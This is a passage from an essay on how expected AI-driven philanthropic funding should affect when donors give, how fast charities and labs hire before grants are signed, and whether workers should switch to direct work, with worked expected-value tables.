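Another reader doubted that funding could be so badly timed, because large funders should already have moved money from years when it would do less good to years when it would do more, leaving small donors little to gain by doing the same. This is sound in theory, but the largest funder changed its mind only in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder's expectations of future funding had shifted a lot within a few months. Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and raised that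 to $1 billion in July. It also halved its bar for global health, from about 2,000 to about 1,000.

A global health donor who gave while the bar was 2,000 achieved about twice as much at the margin as one who gave after July. The change also reduced the advantage of giving early from then on, because Coefficient had already brought so much spending forward.

### How likely does the new money have to be?

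Suppose a donor has $10,000 for a charity that receives $1 million from others this year. If new money arrives, the charity will receive $10 million next year. If not, it will receive $1 million again. Under the logarithmic formula, a dollar worth 1 unit this year will be worth 0.1 units next year with the new money and 1 unit without it. If *p* is the probability that the money arrives,

expected value of a dollar next year = 0.1*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.9*p*

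This is less than 1 whenever *p* is above zero, so even a small chance of new money favours giving now. Waiting can be better only if it brings some benefit, such as a 10% return on the savings or the chance to find a project that is twice as good. The charity might also need the money more next year. For example, a fall in AI share prices could stop the new donations and make existing donors cut back, reducing the charity's income to $500,000. A dollar would then be worth 2 units.

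The table gives the lowest probability of new money at which giving now is still better.

| Benefit of waiting | Income stays at $1 million without new money | Income falls to $500,000 without new money |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any chance above zero | 53% |
| 10% return on savings | 10% | 57% |
| A project twice as good | 56% | 79% |

The decision depends on the probability that the money will reach this particular charity next year, which can be much lower than the probability of a stock market listing. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a company lists, a 60% chance that its employees then give within the year and a 40% chance that they choose this kind of work. The combined probability is 18%, and it rises only to 24% once the company has listed. At either probability, giving now is better in just two of the table's six cases.

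The thresholds should be lower if giving the $10,000 early helps the charity prepare to use later donations, an advantage the example leaves out. This matters most when the gift pays for something slow, such as training a manager, and hardly at all when it covers this month's rent.

### Hiring before a grant is signed

A laboratory has ten researchers and a reserve of $1.5 million. Signed grants cover the researchers' costs of $2 million a year. The laboratory expects to receive a grant in six months that would pay for ten more people. Each new hire would cost $200,000 a year, need six months of training before doing useful work, and be entitled to three months' notice.

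| Plan | Reserve left if the grant never comes | Work lost if the grant comes on time |
|---|---|---|
| Hire all ten now | $0 | None |
| Hire three now and seven once the grant is signed | $1.05 million | 3.5 researcher-years |
| Hire nobody until the grant is signed | $1.5 million | 5 researcher-years |

Hiring all ten people would use $1 million of the reserve in six months, and their notice pay would use the rest if the grant didn't come. Even if it did come, a three-month delay would empty the reserve. With three new people, the laboratory would spend $50,000 a month on them and could wait more than two years for the grant. If the grant never came, the laboratory would still have enough to pay its original team for about six months if an existing grant was late.

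Hiring too early would do more harm than hiring too late. If the laboratory hires too late, it loses up to five researcher-years of work, but it can start recruiting on the day the grant is signed. If it hires too early, ten people can lose their jobs, and the original researchers have no protection against the next delay. Hiring in stages gives up some work if the grant arrives as expected, but avoids most of the damage if it doesn't. The first three hires should be the people who take longest to find or train, such as managers, since the other seven will need them.

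Organisations can also prepare in ways that would be useful even without a boom. GiveDirectly sends its cash transfers by mobile phone and sells recipients phones for about $15. According to AsiaOne, it raised investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for many more phones. If the new donations are small, GiveDirectly may have spent too much on the supply chain, but can still use it to reach people. An AI safety laboratory could similarly write its training materials and keep a list of good candidates before it can afford to hire them.

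A signed commitment is much safer than a forecast, though it may not last. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes plans to expand its research quickly. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. But Coefficient called its own increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". A recipient that hires permanent staff because of one unusually large year is therefore still relying on a forecast of later funding.

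Funders can limit this risk by funding an organisation's growth in stages. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes a programme for new funds that offers $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years to develop a plan. Funds ready to operate at scale can get $10 million to $50 million or more over up to three years. If later donors don't appear, the first grant will have paid for a plan and perhaps a leader, but not a large staff.

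Coefficient was willing to act before it knew how much money would come. It thought future funding for global health was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and preferred to correct its course later. That is reasonable for an organisation that can raise its bar for funding and make fewer grants if less money arrives than it expected. A laboratory with nine months of reserves could be right to hire more slowly, even if it accepted the whole forecast.

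Organisations can also act on a forecast by hiring fundraisers to approach Anthropic employees, but this is wasteful if they all do it. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* points out that hundreds of organisations could each employ several people to contact the same few dozen donors. It recommends applying to funds instead, and reports that most of these Anthropic employees prefer to choose a fund manager they trust. The writer disclosed working for an organisation that recommends funds to Anthropic donors. Readers objected that there are few existing funds and their managers think alike, so unusual projects could lose out. An organisation whose work the main funds have already rejected has a better case for approaching donors itself.

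### Changing careers

In *Preparing for a Flush Future* (February 2026), Sam Anschell called it a great time to move into "direct work", or jobs in the field itself. He expected more openings in the coming years and thought people who joined early would gain the experience that later jobs required. He particularly encouraged people to start organisations that could use large sums well. He expected less from "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. If a cause's funding doubled, he thought the marginal opportunity might be only half as cost-effective, as the logarithmic formula predicts.

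Anschell warned that Anthropic's value could change quickly and that share prices could collapse. A reader of an earlier post by Kim thought people should be very cautious about hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on Anthropic's listing. Many people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund appeared, a few months before it collapsed. According to the reader, funding then returned to its old level, but more people were competing for it, so it became much harder to get than before. The reader had no data but wondered whether hundreds of people had come to regret their choices.

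A worker's decision depends heavily on what happens if the expected money doesn't come. Suppose a programmer donates $100,000 a year, and a year of her direct work would do as much good as $80,000 of donations does today. If funding doubles, her donations will do only as much good as $50,000 does today, so she would do more good by moving to direct work. If funding stays flat, she would do more good by continuing to donate. The table shows how likely the doubling must be for a move to be worthwhile, judged over one year.

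| If she moves and funding stays flat | Chance of doubling needed |
|---|---|
| She keeps the new job | 40% |
| She loses it and is back in her old job after six months | 63% |
| She loses it and can't donate anything that year | 77% |

An agreement letting her return to her old employer therefore lowers the chance she needs from 77% to 63%. A job already covered by signed grants lowers it further. Before resigning, she should ask how long the new employer's money will last and whether her post depends on an unapproved grant.

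The listing has since happened, so Anschell's advice looks better than it did in February. But until the lock-ups end, someone who leaves a job to found an organisation that only Anthropic's donors would support still takes much of the risk that Kim's reader described, and much more than someone with an offer from an established laboratory. Anschell also suggested volunteering and part-time projects, which let people test whether the work suits them while keeping their income.

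### What a range adds

People can easily repeat a single figure without its conditions. TNW reported that Alexander Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would complete their planned listings. A reader who saw only the $40 billion wouldn't know that it depended on those listings.

Even a correct average can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a laboratory now receives $1 million a year, and a forecaster expects it to get another $2 million next year. That figure is an average of three outcomes.

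| New money | Probability | Laboratory's total income | Value of the next dollar (this year = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $1 million | 1.00 |
| $1 million | 50% | $2 million | 0.50 |
| $5 million | 30% | $6 million | 0.17 |

A donor who saw only the average would expect a total income of $3 million and value next year's dollar at 0.33. Weighting the three outcomes gives 0.50, because a dollar does most good when the new money doesn't arrive. Using only the average therefore makes giving early look better than it is. The donor would wait only if they expected to find a project more than three times as good next year, although one more than twice as good would justify waiting.

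There is a 70% chance that the laboratory could pay for no more than five people, although $2 million would be enough to hire ten. It could hire a few now, add others as grants are signed, and draw up a plan for 25 in case the $5 million arrives. Someone with a job offer from the laboratory would learn that there is a 20% chance of no new money, and could ask for a contract that guarantees enough pay to cover a job search.
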